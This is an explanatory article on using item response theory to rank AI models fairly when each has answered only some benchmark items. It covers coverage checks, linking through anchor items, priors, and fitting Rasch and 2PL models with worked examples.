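# Placing AI models on a common scale when each has answered only some of the items

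## What a common scale adds to an incomplete table of results

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models by scoring their responses to large sets of questions or tasks. The results form a table with a row for each model, and the usual summary of a row is an average, such as the share of problems the model solved or the share of dangerous requests it refused. Averages compare models fairly when every model has answered the same questions, but the table often has gaps because tests gain questions after the first models have taken them, budgets run out, or automatic graders fail on some responses. Psychometricians, the statisticians behind school and aptitude tests, have long faced the same problem, because examinees who take different tests still need comparable scores. Their main tool, item response theory, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each examinee together,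 so that examinees can be compared on one scale even if they answered different questions.

### The table and its gaps

The table is usually called the response matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, defines it as having one row per model and one column per item, where an item is a single question, task or prompt whose response is scored. Each cell holds the score, or is empty if the model was not given the item. In tests of agents, a row usually stands for a model plus its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and lets it act in steps), so an estimate made from that row describes the two together.

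Coverage is the share of cells that hold a score, in the whole matrix or for a single model or item. A matrix is unbalanced when models differ in how many items, or which kinds of items, they answered. Two models with 100 answers each have equal coverage, but the matrix is still unbalanced if one answered most of the easy items.

LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, shows how such a matrix comes about. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected problems from programming contests and tagged each with its contest date, because a model may have seen an older problem and its solution in its training data. One DeepSeek model did markedly worse on problems that the contest site LeetCode released after August 2023, which suggests that it had trained on some of the earlier ones. The benchmark therefore keeps adding new problems, and models that aren't run again have no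 results for them. The textbook's version has 72 models and 1,055 problems, and 88.8% of its 75,960 cells are full. The 8,500 or so empty cells fall in blocks, because older models took an edition of 713 or 880 problems and lack results for all the later ones. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *LiveCodeBench* reproduces, those two editions end in September 2024 and January 2025. A model that took the smaller edition has a coverage of 68%.

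(What a cell holds also needs checking. The textbook lists LiveCodeBench scores as pass rates between 0 and 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench*, the data page for the same matrix, gives a scale of 0 or 1 but leaves the rows taken only from the leaderboard as aggregate pass rates. The formula below is for scores of 0 or 1.)

The simplest way to handle an incomplete table is to keep only the items with results for every model. The LiveCodeBench analysis in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) does this for the models it evaluates. The comparison is fair, but applying the same rule to all 72 models would leave at most 713 problems and discard the newest 342, which are the least likely to have leaked into training data. Dropping models with incomplete results also loses data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight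 safety benchmarks, but its study of what the benchmarks have in common kept only the 134 with a valid score on every retained item. Of the excluded models, 35 had complete responses and were dropped only because a grader had failed on at least one of them.

The other easy course is to average whatever items each model answered. This works if the missing items are interchangeable with the rest, but the evidence for that is mixed for LiveCodeBench. The contest sites labelled 24% of the 511 problems in the May 2024 edition as hard, and 25% of those released from September 2023 onward, so the share of hard problems barely changed over that period. But those labels describe difficulty for human contestants, and they stop long before the 1,055th problem. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) used one month's scores to predict another's, for 28 models merged into 20 families. The average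 error was 8.2 percentage points for adjacent months and 18.7 points for months a year apart, so something about the problems, or about how the models relate to them, changes with time.

### Position and difficulty

A common scale keeps all the answers and tries to account for which items each model met. It is a latent scale: an unobserved dimension, inferred from the responses, on which models and items both have a place. A model's place is its position, written θ (theta). An item's place is its difficulty, written b. The simplest item response model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, makes the chance of a response scored 1 depend on the distance between the two and on nothing else:

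P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when its position equals the item's difficulty. That chance approaches 100% as the model's position rises above the difficulty and 0% as it falls below.

| θ − b | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a response scored 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

Many evaluators run models at a setting where each model gives nearly the same answer to an item every time. One can then read P as the share of items at that difficulty on which the model's response would score 1, so the chance need not come from randomness inside the model.

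Some papers, such as *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026), give each item an easiness, which is its difficulty with the sign reversed. A reader who misses this will mistake the easiest items for the hardest.

A formula like this allows comparison across different items because an item's difficulty cancels out when we compare two models' odds on it. The odds are the chance of a 1 divided by the chance of a 0, which under the Rasch model is exp(θ − b). Dividing one model's odds on an item by another model's odds on the same item removes b and leaves exp of the difference between their positions. For example, a model at 0 and a model at 0.5 have odds of 2.72 and 4.48 on an item with b = −1, and 0.37 and 0.61 on an item with b = +1. On both items, the second model's odds are 1.65 times the first's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* explains that this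 property allows any subset of items to be used to estimate a model's position, provided that the items' difficulties have already been estimated and the Rasch model fits the data. This is a strong proviso. The formula fails if one model beats another at mathematics but loses to it at coding, and the two-parameter model, in which items also differ in how sharply they separate models, does not remove that problem.

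The scale has no natural zero, because adding 3 to every model's position and every item's difficulty would leave all the predicted chances unchanged. We can therefore say that one model is half a unit above another, but not that it is twice as able, just as we can't say that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C.

The formula can also measure a disposition, with a 1 marking a behaviour, such as refusing a request, instead of a correct answer. A model's position then measures how readily it behaves that way, and a higher position does not mean a better model. "Difficulty" is an awkward name for b here, since a low b means that nearly every model refuses the request and a high b means that only the models most ready to refuse do so. The coding of the scores also needs care, because benchmarks usually give the 1 to whatever they reward. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a 1 generally means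 that the model refused a harmful request, but on OR-Bench-Hard, a test of needless refusals, it means that the model answered. Positions on that test correlated negatively with positions on two of the harmful-request tests (between −0.67 and −0.77). A single scale of readiness to refuse therefore requires flipping the OR-Bench-Hard scores first.

### How an average can reverse the order

Suppose a test has only easy items, with difficulty b = −1, and hard items, with b = +1. Model A has ability θ = 0 and model B has θ = 0.5, so B is stronger. Each model answers 100 items, but A is given mostly easy ones and B mostly hard ones.

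| | Easy items | Chance on each | Hard items | Chance on each | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0) | 80 | 73% | 20 | 27% | 64% |
| Model B (θ = 0.5) | 20 | 82% | 80 | 38% | 47% |

Model B is more likely than model A to answer an item correctly, whether the item is easy or hard, yet its average is 17 points lower. If each model had answered equal numbers of easy and hard items, the expected averages would have been 50% for A and 60% for B.

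We can correct the reversal by treating the difficulties as known and finding the position at which a model's expected number of 1s equals the number observed. B scored about 47. On B's mix of items, the expected score is 36 at θ = 0, 47 at θ = 0.5 and 58 at θ = 1, so B's estimated position is 0.5. The same method places A, which scored 64, at 0. This restores the models' true order, even if they answered no items in common.

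That correction comes entirely from the item difficulties. If an analyst wrongly gave every item a difficulty of 0, the same search would put A at about 0.57 and B at −0.14, and the reversal would reappear in new units. In practice, analysts don't know the difficulties beforehand. They have to estimate them from the responses of other models, and those responses have to connect A's items with B's.

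The same example applies to dispositions. Suppose the items are harmful requests, with b = −1 for flagrant ones and b = +1 for borderline ones. Model A would seem more willing to refuse because it received mostly flagrant requests, and someone looking for a cautious model would pick the wrong one.

When the table is complete, the Rasch model ranks models in the same order as their averages, because it places each model using only its number of 1s. The case for a common scale therefore depends on results being missing, and on which ones are missing. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) tested this in a simulation with ten systems, ten items and 100 trials in each filled cell, leaving up to 70% of the cells empty. It measured the rank correlation between the order by average and the true order, which is 1 when the two agree and near 0 when they are unrelated. When the gaps followed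 difficulty, so that some systems met mainly easy items and others mainly hard ones, the correlation fell as low as 0.24. When the gaps were random, it never fell below 0.77. The order from a two-parameter item response model had a correlation of at least 0.993 throughout, but this is a best case because Kang generated the responses from the same formula that the model then fitted. However the responses are generated, the average can mislead when items differ in difficulty and models meet different mixtures of them.

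### A wrong order and an unsettled one

Gaps that follow difficulty cause bias, an error in a fixed direction that more data of the same kind will not remove. If A answers 800 easy items and 200 hard ones, and B answers 200 easy and 800 hard, their expected averages are still 64% and 47%. The order is still wrong, but it looks more secure because it now rests on ten times as many answers.

Random gaps leave the comparison right on average but make any single result less certain. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate would typically be from its long-run average if one could repeat the whole exercise. A model with an even chance of getting each item right would average 50% over 100 items, but it might score 46% on one run and 55% on the next. The standard error of its score is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100, or 5 percentage points.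 Quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error, so with 400 items it is 2.5 points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly 1.96) on either side of the estimate, so a score of 50% on those 100 items has an interval from about 40% to 60%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the test many times and drew an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, as long as the estimate has no bias.

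When a model has answered only a few items, its rank can be uncertain even if the mix of items is fair. Suppose that B answers just ten items, five easy and five hard. Its expected average is still the correct 60%, but the standard error is now about 14 points and the interval runs from roughly 33% to 87%. A's 50% on an evenly mixed set lies well inside that interval, so these results don't justify ranking either model above the other.

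The confidence interval around a model's average accounts only for chance, so it does not reveal bias. Missing answers can bias an average or make it less precise, and LiveCodeBench shows that one can happen with little of the other. For a model that solves about half the problems, the standard error is 1.9 points if it answers 713 of them and 1.5 if it answers all 1,055. An older model that missed a third of the test therefore loses little precision. If its average is misleading, the reason will be that the missing problems were harder or easier than the ones it answered, and widening the interval would not correct this. A model that is expensive to run and was tested on only 30 evenly chosen problems is in the opposite position. Its average is unbiased, but its standard error is about 9 points, which more answers would reduce.

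## Check coverage and whether the models can be linked

In psychometrics, calibration means estimating item difficulties from responses, and linking means placing models that answered different items on one scale, using other responses that connect those items. A program can print plausible positions even where linking has failed, so it is best to check the table of responses before fitting anything.

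### Decide what counts as a row

The first step is to define the rows, because every later count depends on them. Stanford AIMS Lab lists SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects, as a table with 500 items and 134 rows, each a combination of model and scaffold. Many models also run at several reasoning settings, which control how much they reason before answering, and each setting could have its own row.

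Merging results from different settings can create a false link between sets of items. Suppose an evaluator ran one model at high effort on coding items and at low effort on mathematics items. If the results are merged into one row, the model seems to have answered both sets under the same conditions. Any drop in its score from the lower effort would then make the mathematics items seem harder than they are, and every model that answered only those items would be rated too high.

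For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public benchmark scores and kept one setting per model, usually the one its developer features. When sources disagreed about a score, they preferred the release announcement. For example, one of their records lists GPT-5.2's score on the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest, as the 100% that OpenAI announced, and includes the 99% from a model card only as an alternative.

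Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a model's highest score when it had results under several settings. This favours models with more runs. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, the better of two independent runs will average about 52.8%. Ho and colleagues also left out the many scaffold-specific entries on SWE-bench Verified, partly because a model in a special scaffold seldom has results on other benchmarks and so does little to link them.

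Analysts also need to decide how to handle near-duplicate models. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking to which anyone could submit a model. Many entries were versions of a few base models that contributors had trained further, merged with one another or compressed. Hardy and colleagues warn that treating these as independent models makes the results look more precise than they are and skews them towards the dominant model families.

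The tilt can be large. Suppose ten unrelated models have about the same position and five of them solve an item, so the item's estimated difficulty equals that position. If we then add ten compressed copies of one model that failed, only five of the twenty rows show a correct answer, and the estimated difficulty rises by 1.1 units even though the copies add no new information about the item. An analyst can keep one row per family, give the family's rows less weight, or include the sources of dependence in the statistical model, as Hardy and colleagues did.

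### Count responses and overlaps

The next step is to count the 1s and 0s separately in each row and column. An item that every model answered correctly is evidently easy for this group, but the responses put no lower limit on its difficulty. Similarly, they put no upper limit on the position of a model with a perfect score.

Models often have few scores. Ho and colleagues treated each benchmark as a single item. After they dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is 19% coverage, or about seven scores per model. When they loosened the cutoff, most models' positions stayed similar, but more models came out implausibly high or low.

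Models can each answer many items but have few in common, so the analyst should also tabulate overlaps. Let F be the response matrix with each recorded response replaced by 1 and each empty cell by 0. Then FFᵀ gives the number of items that each pair of models shares, and FᵀF gives the number of models that answered both items in each pair.

Overlap shrinks faster than coverage. If the gaps fall at random in a test of 100 items, two models with 50% coverage share about 25 items, while two with 20% coverage share about four. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that pairs of benchmarks in their table often share only 5 to 12 of its 84 models, even after they removed the emptiest rows and columns. Ho and colleagues chart the overlap for every pair of benchmarks in order of release, which is useful when the scale has to connect old benchmarks with new ones.

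LiveCodeBench passes this check easily. As long as its later editions kept the earlier problems, any two models share hundreds of items.

### Find the blocks that share nothing

Two models with no items in common can still be compared if a third model answered some of the items each one answered, or if a longer chain of this kind connects them. You can find everything linked to a given model by marking the items it answered, then marking every model that answered any of those items, and repeating until there is nothing new to mark. Any models or items still unmarked belong to a separate block.

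Here is a table of four models and six items that falls into two blocks:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | | | |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| Model C | | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model D | | | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Rasch model can be fitted within the first block. Exactly one of the two models solved each item, so the three items get the same difficulty. Model A solved two of the three, so its estimate is 0.69 above that difficulty, and B's is 0.69 below. In the second block, the estimates for C and D are likewise 0.69 above and below the items' shared difficulty.

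But items 4 to 6 might be school arithmetic or research mathematics. If we add 3 to the positions of C and D and to the difficulties of items 4, 5 and 6, every predicted chance in the table stays the same, because each full cell depends only on the distance between a model and an item in the same block. Any Rasch scale has one arbitrary origin, but this table has two, so we can't use it to tell whether C is better than A.

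Twelve of the table's 24 cells are filled, but coverage is a poor guide to whether the models can be linked. Nine filled cells would be enough to connect the four models and six items if they were in the right places. Random gaps seldom split a table into separate blocks unless it is very sparse. In a large tournament where chance decides who meets, the n competitors will probably form one connected network if the share of pairs that meet is comfortably above ln(n)/n, which is about 4.6% for 100 competitors. Separate blocks more often come from decisions about which models answer which items, as when two laboratories each test their own models on private items.

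### A link has to run both ways

Suppose model B now tries item 4 and fails. The table is connected, but maximum likelihood still has no finite answer. This method picks the positions and difficulties that make the observed responses most probable. Moving the whole second block upward makes B's failure more probable without changing the probability of any other response, so the best-fitting gap between the blocks is infinite.

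If A then tries item 5 and succeeds, moving the second block upward makes that success less probable, so the gap between the blocks has a finite estimate. With the distances inside each block held fixed, the best estimate puts the two blocks level, but the gap has a standard error of about 1.5 units because the estimate rests on only two cells.

L. R. Ford published the general rule for paired comparisons in 1957. Hunter (2004) restates it in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* as a requirement that, however the competitors are divided into two groups, someone in each group has beaten someone in the other. Hunter describes two ways to break the rule. If the groups never meet, there is no basis for rating competitors in one against those in the other. If they meet but one group wins every time, doubling the winning group's strengths always improves the fit, so no best estimate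 exists.

The Rasch model is a contest of this kind between models and items. Give each model a strength of exp(θ) and each item a strength of exp(b), and the chance of a 1 becomes

P = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + exp(b))

which is the formula for paired comparisons that Hunter studies. To check the condition, draw an arrow from the model to the item for every 1, and from the item to the model for every 0. Finite and unique estimates require a route along the arrows from every point to every other point. Fischer (1981), in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model*, gave the necessary and sufficient conditions for the Rasch model, and for incomplete data they amount to a directed graph being completely connected in this way.

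Some software runs this check automatically. Winsteps, a program for fitting Rasch models, displays a warning that data may be "ambiguously connected", according to Winsteps' *Missing data*. Winsteps' *Subsets and connection ambiguities in the data* explains that the program then reports which items and persons belong together. General-purpose statistical packages may not give this warning, but most graph libraries can find the strongly connected components of a directed graph in one line of code.

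A complete table can fail as well. For example, old and new models might all take the same easy and hard items, with the new models solving every easy item and the old models failing every hard one. The old models then differ from one another only on easy items, and the new models only on hard items. Every arrow between the two halves of the table runs from the new models and hard items to the old models and easy items. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, a note on Rasch measurement, points out that distances are measurable only if some responses go against the expected order, with a stronger examinee failing an easier item or a weaker one passing a harder item.

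A set of benchmarks comes close to this pattern when some are too easy for the new models and the rest are too hard for the old ones. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and most scores are near the floor. The remedy is to add items of medium difficulty, which the better old models sometimes solve and the weaker new ones sometimes fail. Adding more models that score zero wouldn't help.

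### Why a prior hides the problem

Many programs never return an infinite estimate because they add a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any responses, about which values are plausible. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero. The method of Ho and colleagues penalises large values, which has much the same effect.

With a prior, the one-way link in the small table gives a finite gap, but the gap's size depends on the prior. If B failed item 4 and no other response crosses the blocks, we can hold the distances inside each block fixed and give the gap a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The most probable gap is then 0.28 units if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 1.2 units if it is 3, and 2.8 units if it is 10.

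When no response crosses the blocks, the same kind of prior places the blocks at the same level, and A and C come out equal. A reader would mistake this for a finding. To check for this, the analyst can raise the centre of the prior by 1 for every model and item in the second block and refit the statistical model. If C and D rise by 1 and the fit to the responses is unchanged, the gap between the blocks came entirely from the prior. If the blocks were strongly linked, C and D would hardly move.

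A prior that assumes the two blocks have equal averages is sensible if the blocks are random halves of one group of models, and the published ranking can state that assumption. That prior is much harder to defend when one block contains last year's models and the other contains this year's.

### Anchor items and bridging models

Evaluators can create links by using anchor items, which several groups of models answer, or bridging models, which answer several groups of items. In the small table, giving item 1 to all four models would make it an anchor item, and running model A on all six items would make it a bridging model.

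When an analyst calibrates each block separately, every anchor item has two estimated difficulties, one on each block's scale. Under the Rasch model, the two should differ by the same amount for every anchor, apart from chance. The analyst adds the average difference (first block minus second) to every position and difficulty in the second block. With a bridging model, the analyst compares its two estimated positions instead. Fitting both blocks together puts them on a common scale in one step.

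Any error in the correction applies to the whole block. Suppose five anchors link an older block of models to a newer one, and one anchor has leaked into the newer models' training data, which makes it look 2 units easier for them. The average difference is then off by 2/5, so every model in the newer block rises by 0.4 units, enough to raise a 50% chance on an item to 60%. Newer models that never saw the leaked item benefit too. The order within the block stays the same, so nobody looking at that block alone would notice the error. Recomputing the shift with each anchor left out in turn would reveal it, since dropping the leaked anchor changes the shift by 0.4. This check doesn't work if most of the anchors have leaked.

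LiveCodeBench is exposed to this risk. The only problems that both its old and new models have tried are the older ones, which newer models are most likely to have seen in training. If they have seen them, the newer models will look too strong, and the latest problems, which only the newer models have tried, will look too hard.

A similar fault can affect bridging models. A developer may update a model without changing its name, or an evaluator may change the scaffold between one set of items and the next. The change in the model then appears in the linking as a difference between the items. Using several bridging models from different developers is safer than using one, and evaluators should record the exact version and settings each time.

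### The older case of roll-call votes

Political scientists have worked on this problem since the 1980s. A roll-call record is a response matrix with legislators as rows, votes as columns and yes or no in each cell. The scale measures a disposition, usually from left to right. Members of the US House and Senate mostly vote on different motions, so their records form two blocks.

Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, the best-known family of roll-call scales. The version that covers both chambers of Congress links them through politicians who served in both, and assumes they kept the same position when they moved. That is a strong assumption for a politician who went from representing a safe district to representing a whole state.

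When people don't move between institutions, something else has to link them. Michael Bailey's 2007 scale for the Supreme Court, Congress and the presidency used public positions that presidents and members of Congress had taken on court cases. These positions serve as additional responses to the items the justices voted on. In 2011 Boris Shor and Nolan McCarty compared the legislatures of different US states using a questionnaire that many state and federal candidates had answered. The questions were anchors, and the legislators who answered them were bridges to the votes in their own chambers. This method works only if politicians' survey answers reflect the same disposition as their votes.

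Stephen Jessee raised a different objection in 2016, about studies that place ordinary citizens and politicians on one scale. Shared questions can connect the two groups, but the data contain far more citizens. If answers to the questions correlate differently among citizens than among politicians, a joint calibration mostly fits the citizens' answers and places the politicians on the scale those answers define.

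A leaderboard full of small open models and their variants could do the same to a handful of frontier models. An analyst can check for this by estimating the item difficulties from each group separately, then placing all the models with each set. If a model's standing relative to the others depends on which set is used, the two groups don't share a scale, even though the table is connected.

### Linking whole benchmarks

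Most public results are averages over a benchmark, with no record of individual answers. Ho and colleagues link models through these averages. They treat each benchmark as if it were a single item and predict a model's score on it with a formula that, in the notation used here, is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

This is the Rasch formula, except that each benchmark has a discrimination, a, which sets how quickly its scores rise with a model's position. Fitting it means finding the positions, difficulties and discriminations that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus the penalty on large values.

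A model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, but they can be linked through other models that took some of each one's benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research institute, ran some of the evaluations with a consistent set-up across models. The rest of the data comes from outside sources, which generally didn't use the same scaffold for every model, so a link through those benchmarks can reflect differences in set-up as well as in ability.

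The paper also uses the term "anchor benchmark" in a different sense. It fixes the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its discrimination at 1, which only sets the origin and unit of the scale. Using a different benchmark changed the results very little. That is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it isn't evidence that the links are sound, because apart from the effect of the penalty, the choice only relabels the scale. Dropping random sets of benchmarks and refitting is a better test. Over 100 such fits, the estimated rate of progress had a median of 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the values fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore doesn't depend on one or two benchmarks, though the position of a model with only four scores still might.

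Ho and colleagues point out a weakness of their method: splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, because the fit would have two columns for it instead of one. Suppose a model's mathematics score fits a position of 2 and its coding score fits a position of 1. If the two benchmarks have equal weight, the model's overall position is about 1.5. Splitting the mathematics benchmark moves it to about 1.67, although the model's answers haven't changed.

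Item-level data avoid this because each question counts once, whatever the benchmark is called. With averages, MMLU, a broad knowledge test of roughly 16,000 questions, takes up one column, and so does a 30-problem contest. Choosing the columns therefore also sets the weights. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged many variants of the same benchmark, but their table still has separate columns for three sittings of HMMT, a student mathematics tournament. Anyone fitting a common scale to these columns should decide whether that tournament should count three times.

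### What filtering removes

When the overlaps are thin, the usual remedy is to delete sparse rows and columns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, and only 7.6% of the cells were full. Merging variants brought this down to 181 by 304. They then required at least 15 scores for every model and at least 8 for every benchmark, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks with a coverage of 23.3%. They tried other thresholds too:

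| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per benchmark | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, before merging | No filter, before merging | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 16 | 112 | 70 | 2,246 | 28.6% |
| 15 | 8 | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| 15 | 12 | 61 | 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% |
| 15 | 16 | 53 | 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% |
| 20 | 12 | 41 | 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% |
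| 20 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The filter they adopted tripled the coverage but removed 97 of the 181 models and 1,573 of the 4,177 scores that remained after merging. The surprising last row of the table follows from how such filters work. Removing a model leaves each of its benchmarks with one fewer score, which can push some below their own minimum. Removing those benchmarks takes scores away from other models, and the process repeats until every remaining row and column passes. It stops at 41 models with minimums of 20 and 12, but empties the table with minimums of 20 and 16.

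Zeng and Papailiopoulos call their thresholds a practical balance and say that other choices are equally reasonable. They aim to predict missing scores, and their typical error stayed within about a point across the whole grid. The choice of thresholds matters more for a ranking, because a model that the filter deletes has no rank.

Requiring a minimum number of scores tends to remove models that few people have tested, such as very recent releases, models with restricted access and those from small developers. Of the 84 models that remained, 63 came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, while Mistral, Cohere and ByteDance had one each. These counts partly reflect each developer's popularity and how many models it releases, so the filter's effect is best judged by comparing them with the mix of developers before filtering.

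In LiveCodeBench, a minimum coverage requirement would instead remove older models, whose coverage is 68% or 83%, depending on the edition. Requiring 70% would remove every model that took only the smallest edition, and requiring 85% would also remove those that went no further than the second. Either requirement would remove early models needed as a starting point for measuring progress.

Filtering is becoming more necessary as coverage falls. By August 2026, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection had grown to 283 models and 712 benchmarks. In about three months, the number of benchmarks had more than doubled while the number of models had grown by half, and coverage had fallen to 4.3%. Applying the same thresholds now leaves 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15% coverage.

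An analyst who filters out sparse models should list them by name and compare them with the remaining models on recorded details such as developer, release date and whether the weights are public. The analyst should then repeat the overlap and block checks, because a deleted model may have been the only link between two groups. Analysts can often delete fewer models by estimating item difficulties from the dense part of the table, then placing the sparse models using whichever of those items they answered, with wide intervals where the answers are few. This keeps sparse models in the results without letting them distort the calibration.

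## Fit an item response model with few models and many items

Once the coverage checks show that the models can be linked, the analyst can estimate the models' positions and the item parameters. This is harder for AI evaluations than for school tests. A school test may have forty questions and thousands of examinees, whereas LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems and 72 models, so each problem's parameters are estimated from at most 72 responses.

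### Discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model, or 2PL, drops that assumption and gives each item its own discrimination, a, as Ho and colleagues did for whole benchmarks:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The chance of a 1 is still 50% when θ equals b, but a larger a makes that chance change faster around that point. Setting a to 1 for every item gives the Rasch model.

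| θ − b | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 50% | 56% | 62% |
| a = 1 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| a = 3 | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

Discrimination also changes how much each response counts. The Rasch model uses only the number of 1s a model got on the items it answered, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists this among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status in measurement. Under the 2PL, each 1 counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, so solving one item with a = 3 counts as much as solving three items with a = 1. This weighting makes better use of the data if the discriminations are right, but errors in them give a few items too much influence.

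Multiple-choice questions raise another problem, because a weak model can guess. The three-parameter model, or 3PL, adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four options, c should be about 0.25. A model at θ = b then has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, so b is no longer the ability at which that chance is 50%. A four-parameter version adds a ceiling below 100%, for items that even strong models sometimes get wrong.

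Papers write these formulas differently, which matters when comparing their estimates. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses b for an easiness term added to aθ. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) multiplies a by 1.702, so a discrimination of 1 in its notation is about 1.7 here.

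### Empty cells drop out of the likelihood

If x is a model's score on an item, maximum likelihood looks for the positions and item parameters with the highest log-likelihood:

log L = Σ [x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over the filled cells only. An empty cell could have held a 1, with chance P, or a 0, with chance 1 − P. These chances add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the cell contributes nothing. There is no need to guess what it would have held, provided that the cell isn't empty because of the response itself.

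Suppose four items have known difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2. An AI model solves the first two, fails the third and never receives the fourth. Under the Rasch model, these three responses give an ability estimate of 0.80, with a standard error of 1.31. Scoring the missing response as a failure would lower the estimate to 0.50. Filling it in with the predicted chance of success, 23%, would leave the estimate at 0.80 but reduce the standard error to 1.15, as though the AI model had answered a fourth item.

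The same formula can handle repeated attempts. If a model solves an item in 3 of 10 runs, the cell contributes 3 log P + 7 log(1 − P). Takayama and Shimizu also use the formula when the data are the probabilities a model assigns to the correct option, replacing x with that probability.

### Fix the origin, spread and sign

The Rasch scale has an arbitrary origin. The 2PL scale also has an arbitrary spread, because doubling every position and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. Its direction is arbitrary too, because reversing the sign of every position, difficulty and discrimination changes no prediction. Analysts usually give the positions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and require every discrimination to be positive.

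If the scale is centred on the models, adding twenty strong new models lowers the position of every older model, even though the older models haven't changed. A leaderboard that publishes updates can avoid this by defining the scale with a fixed set of reference models or items.

Requiring positive discriminations can also hide a coding mistake. If someone pooled OR-Bench-Hard with tests of harmful requests and forgot to flip its scores, many of its items would need negative discriminations. The constraint would push those discriminations towards zero, and the items would look uninformative. Before the fit, it therefore helps to check whether any item's 1s come mainly from models with few 1s elsewhere.

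The constraint does not always guarantee the right direction either. Qu and colleagues fitted six benchmarks from many random starting values, and on five of them the positions agreed almost perfectly. On MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, some comparisons between sets of 50 runs had an average correlation of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.36. This would happen if about two of the 50 runs had come out almost in reverse. Running the fit from several starting points, keeping the fit with the highest likelihood and comparing its order with the averages should catch such a reversal.

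### Why discriminations run to infinity

Items that every model passes or fails are as much of a problem for the 2PL as for the Rasch model. The 2PL adds a less obvious one, which arises when an item splits the models perfectly. Suppose six models have positions of −1.25, −0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, and an item with difficulty 0 is solved by the top three only. The higher its discrimination, the more probable those six responses become:

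| Discrimination | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exactly these responses | 9% | 22% | 57% | 85% | 99% |

No finite discrimination fits best, so the estimate keeps growing until the software stops. With few models, this happens to ordinary items too. In a test of 1,000 items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, about 88 would show this pattern by chance, and an unrestrained fit would make them look like the best items in the test.

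A prior on the discrimination a stops its estimate from growing without limit. Suppose the logarithm of a has a bell-curve prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the positions and difficulty held fixed, the most probable discrimination for the item above is about 1.4. The perfect split still raises the estimate above 1, the centre of the prior, but the prior uses what we know about typical items to limit how far six responses can move it.

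Priors on position do the same for a model with a perfect score. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as its prior. Under the Rasch model, that prior would put a model that solved all five of its items at about 1.2, and one that solved all fifty at about 2.8, if every item had difficulty 0.

With so few models, the positions and difficulties need priors as well as the discriminations. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a 2PL fit to 15 models with a penalty that held discriminations near 1. No discrimination exceeded 1.70, but the positions ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 and the difficulties from −31.9 to 25.2, and the fit did not converge. Predictions depend only on the product a(θ − b), so even with the discriminations a held near 1, the program could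 make predictions extreme by spreading out the positions θ and difficulties b.

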